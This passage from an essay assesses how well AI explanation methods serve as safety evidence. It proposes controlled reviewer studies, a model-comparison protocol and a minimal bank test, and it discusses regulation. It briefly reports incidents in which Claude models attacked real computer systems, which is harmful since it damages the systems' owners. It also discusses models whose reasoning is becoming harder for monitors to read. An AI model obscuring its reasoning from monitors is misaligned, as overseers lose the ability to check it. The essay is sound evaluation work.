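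A controlled study could test that by including some wrong answers and randomly assigning reviewers to see the explainable model's answers with explanations, the ordinary model's answers with explanations, or answers alone. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 errors from answers alone but only 50 when they also see explanations, the explanations are doing harm, whatever their faithfulness score. The study should also count how often reviewers reject correct answers, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

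The reviewers need to resemble the people who will use the system. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical language may convince a lay reader even when a doctor would see that the reasoning is wrong. They also argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but that a faithful one may still be too technical to use. I agree that explanations must be tested for both faithfulness and usability. A user study with ordinary cases could easily miss the rare decisions that the faithfulness test was meant to catch.

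### A protocol for comparing models

A comparison that supports a safety claim has to rule out several cheaper ways of getting a good result.

| What the tester does | Failure this prevents |
|---|---|
| Match the models' performance on the task | mistaking a difference in ability for a difference in explanations |
| Disclose everything used to train or select the models | treating a score that developers optimised as independent evidence |
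| Include held-out explainers and metrics | mistaking co-adaptation for a general improvement |
| Train each model several times | crediting the method with one lucky run |
| Score random explanations on both models | crediting the explainer with the model's response to altered inputs |
| Report uncertainty for every difference | treating noise as an improvement |
| Measure detection and false alarms on known flaws | overlooking rare bad reasons behind a high average |
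| Retest after further training | relying on a score for a model that has since changed |

Explainability training often lowers accuracy, so to match performance, the tester can compare the explainable model with an equally accurate ordinary one, such as a smaller network or an earlier checkpoint. Comparing it with the best ordinary model available then shows how much accuracy the developer gave up. Two models with equal overall accuracy can still differ in their accuracy on particular groups of people, so a lender or hospital should match performance on those groups as well.

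The disclosure should cover the training loss, the explainer, the baseline value, and any score that developers used to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Yoshikawa and Iwata, for example, used insertion and deletion scores in this way. Testers should choose the held-out explainers and metrics before seeing any results. Otherwise they could try ten and report only the two that favour the new model, and those two would no longer be held out. The crossed design can then distinguish a general improvement from one that appears only with the original explainer.

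A comparison should include several training runs, even when accuracy hardly varies between them. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bogaert and colleagues in which models with similar predictive performance gave substantially different explanations. A language model can also answer the same question differently each time, so a tester should repeat the questions as well as the training.

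A large number of test inputs can make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose developers train both models five times, the average scores differ by 0.05, and each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.04 between runs. The standard error of the difference is 0.04 × √(2/5) = 0.025, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.11, so the training method may have had no effect. Testing one network of each kind on 10,000 photographs would give a much narrower interval, but it would describe only those two networks.

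Retesting matters because explanations can become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A detection rate measured on an older model may therefore overstate the rate for its successor. Fine-tuning can have the same effect within one model, as Dingeto found with RECAP.

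### How developers use explanations now

Leading developers mostly use explanations to find problems, and then look for other evidence. Anthropic used natural-language autoencoders in the audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. The autoencoders helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages. The autoencoders' explanations can be wrong, and sometimes mention phrases that don't appear in the conversation. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across explanations instead of trusting single statements, and tries to confirm those themes with independent methods.

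An explanation must be more reliable to support a claim that a model is safe than to help researchers decide what to check in the training data. A false statement that sends researchers to the data wastes some of their time, but it could let a harmful action through if a monitor relies on the explanation alone.

By December 2026, Anthropic's production monitors included tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. But Lindsey reports that the company's interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Over the previous year, the team had moved from seeking a full account of how networks work to research that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. That work includes investigating incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems, where it matters what the model was computing when it acted.

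Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems where it can measure progress. Google's analysis of written reasoning for Gemini 4 Argon fits this approach because it compared what a model wrote with what its solutions showed. I think this is a better direction for safety evidence than another set of average faithfulness scores, but these teams study particular models and failures, and their work doesn't yet give buyers a common scale for comparing explanations from two developers.

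### Do regulators require comparable scores?

I know of no regulator or standards body that requires developers to report explanation scores that are comparable between models. In the European Union, the details depend heavily on standards that are still being written. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system is presumed to meet a legal requirement if it follows the corresponding harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has formally recognised. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and are still developing the rest.

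The delay was one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Some will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. For general-purpose models, the European Commission hadn't requested any standards by October 2026. It points developers to a code of practice, which doesn't carry the same presumption of compliance.

It may be too early to require a single score. The UK's AI Security Institute studies monitorability, which is how well people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Its *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. If a regulator made insertion scores compulsory today, developers would have a strong incentive to train on insertion, with the results that Hsia and colleagues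 demonstrated. Developers would find it harder to exploit a requirement to disclose what they optimised and to report detection rates on flaws chosen by an outside tester.

### The smallest useful version

Many developers would object that the full protocol costs too much. Two models, five training runs each, four explainers (one of them random) and three metrics produce 120 scores. Computing the scores is often affordable, but no company will train a leading language model ten times to compare explanations. Some explainers also take a lot of compute to run. Anthropic's autoencoders, when first introduced, generated hundreds of tokens for every activation they described, which made them impractical for reading every token of a long transcript.

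The objection is strong against demanding the whole protocol for every release. However, repeated training is needed mainly to show that a training method improves explanations. A bank that wants to know whether a particular model's explanations would reveal its use of postcodes doesn't need new training runs.

The bank could take 3,000 past applications and change only the postcode in each, to another that is realistic for that applicant. If this changes 60 decisions, the bank has 60 cases in which it knows the postcode mattered, and an estimate that about 2% of decisions are sensitive to it. It can then add 60 cases in which several different postcodes made no difference, and check which explanations mention the postcode as a reason. Running the same test on the ordinary model requires only more queries, although the postcode may matter for different applicants.

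If the explanations reveal 57 of the 60 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 86% to 99%. If none of the explanations for the other 60 attributes the decision to the postcode, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%. These ranges are wide, but the bank learns more about this risk from them than it would from an average faithfulness of 0.98.

The bank should also ask the developer whether training rewarded the model for mentioning changed features, since the test would then resemble the training. If it did, the bank needs a held-out test, such as asking reviewers to predict how the model will treat new applicants. The bank can shuffle the explanations between applicants as an easy random control. If reviewers do as well with shuffled explanations as with the real ones, the real ones give them no information about the individual case. The bank would have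 to repeat the test whenever the developer updated the model.

I would treat this as the minimum for a claim about detecting one known kind of bad reason. It can't support a general claim that the model is safe, or show that explainability training caused any advantage over the ordinary model. Developers who want to show causation can run the full protocol on small models, where ten training runs are affordable, then check whether the advantage holds on a few larger ones.
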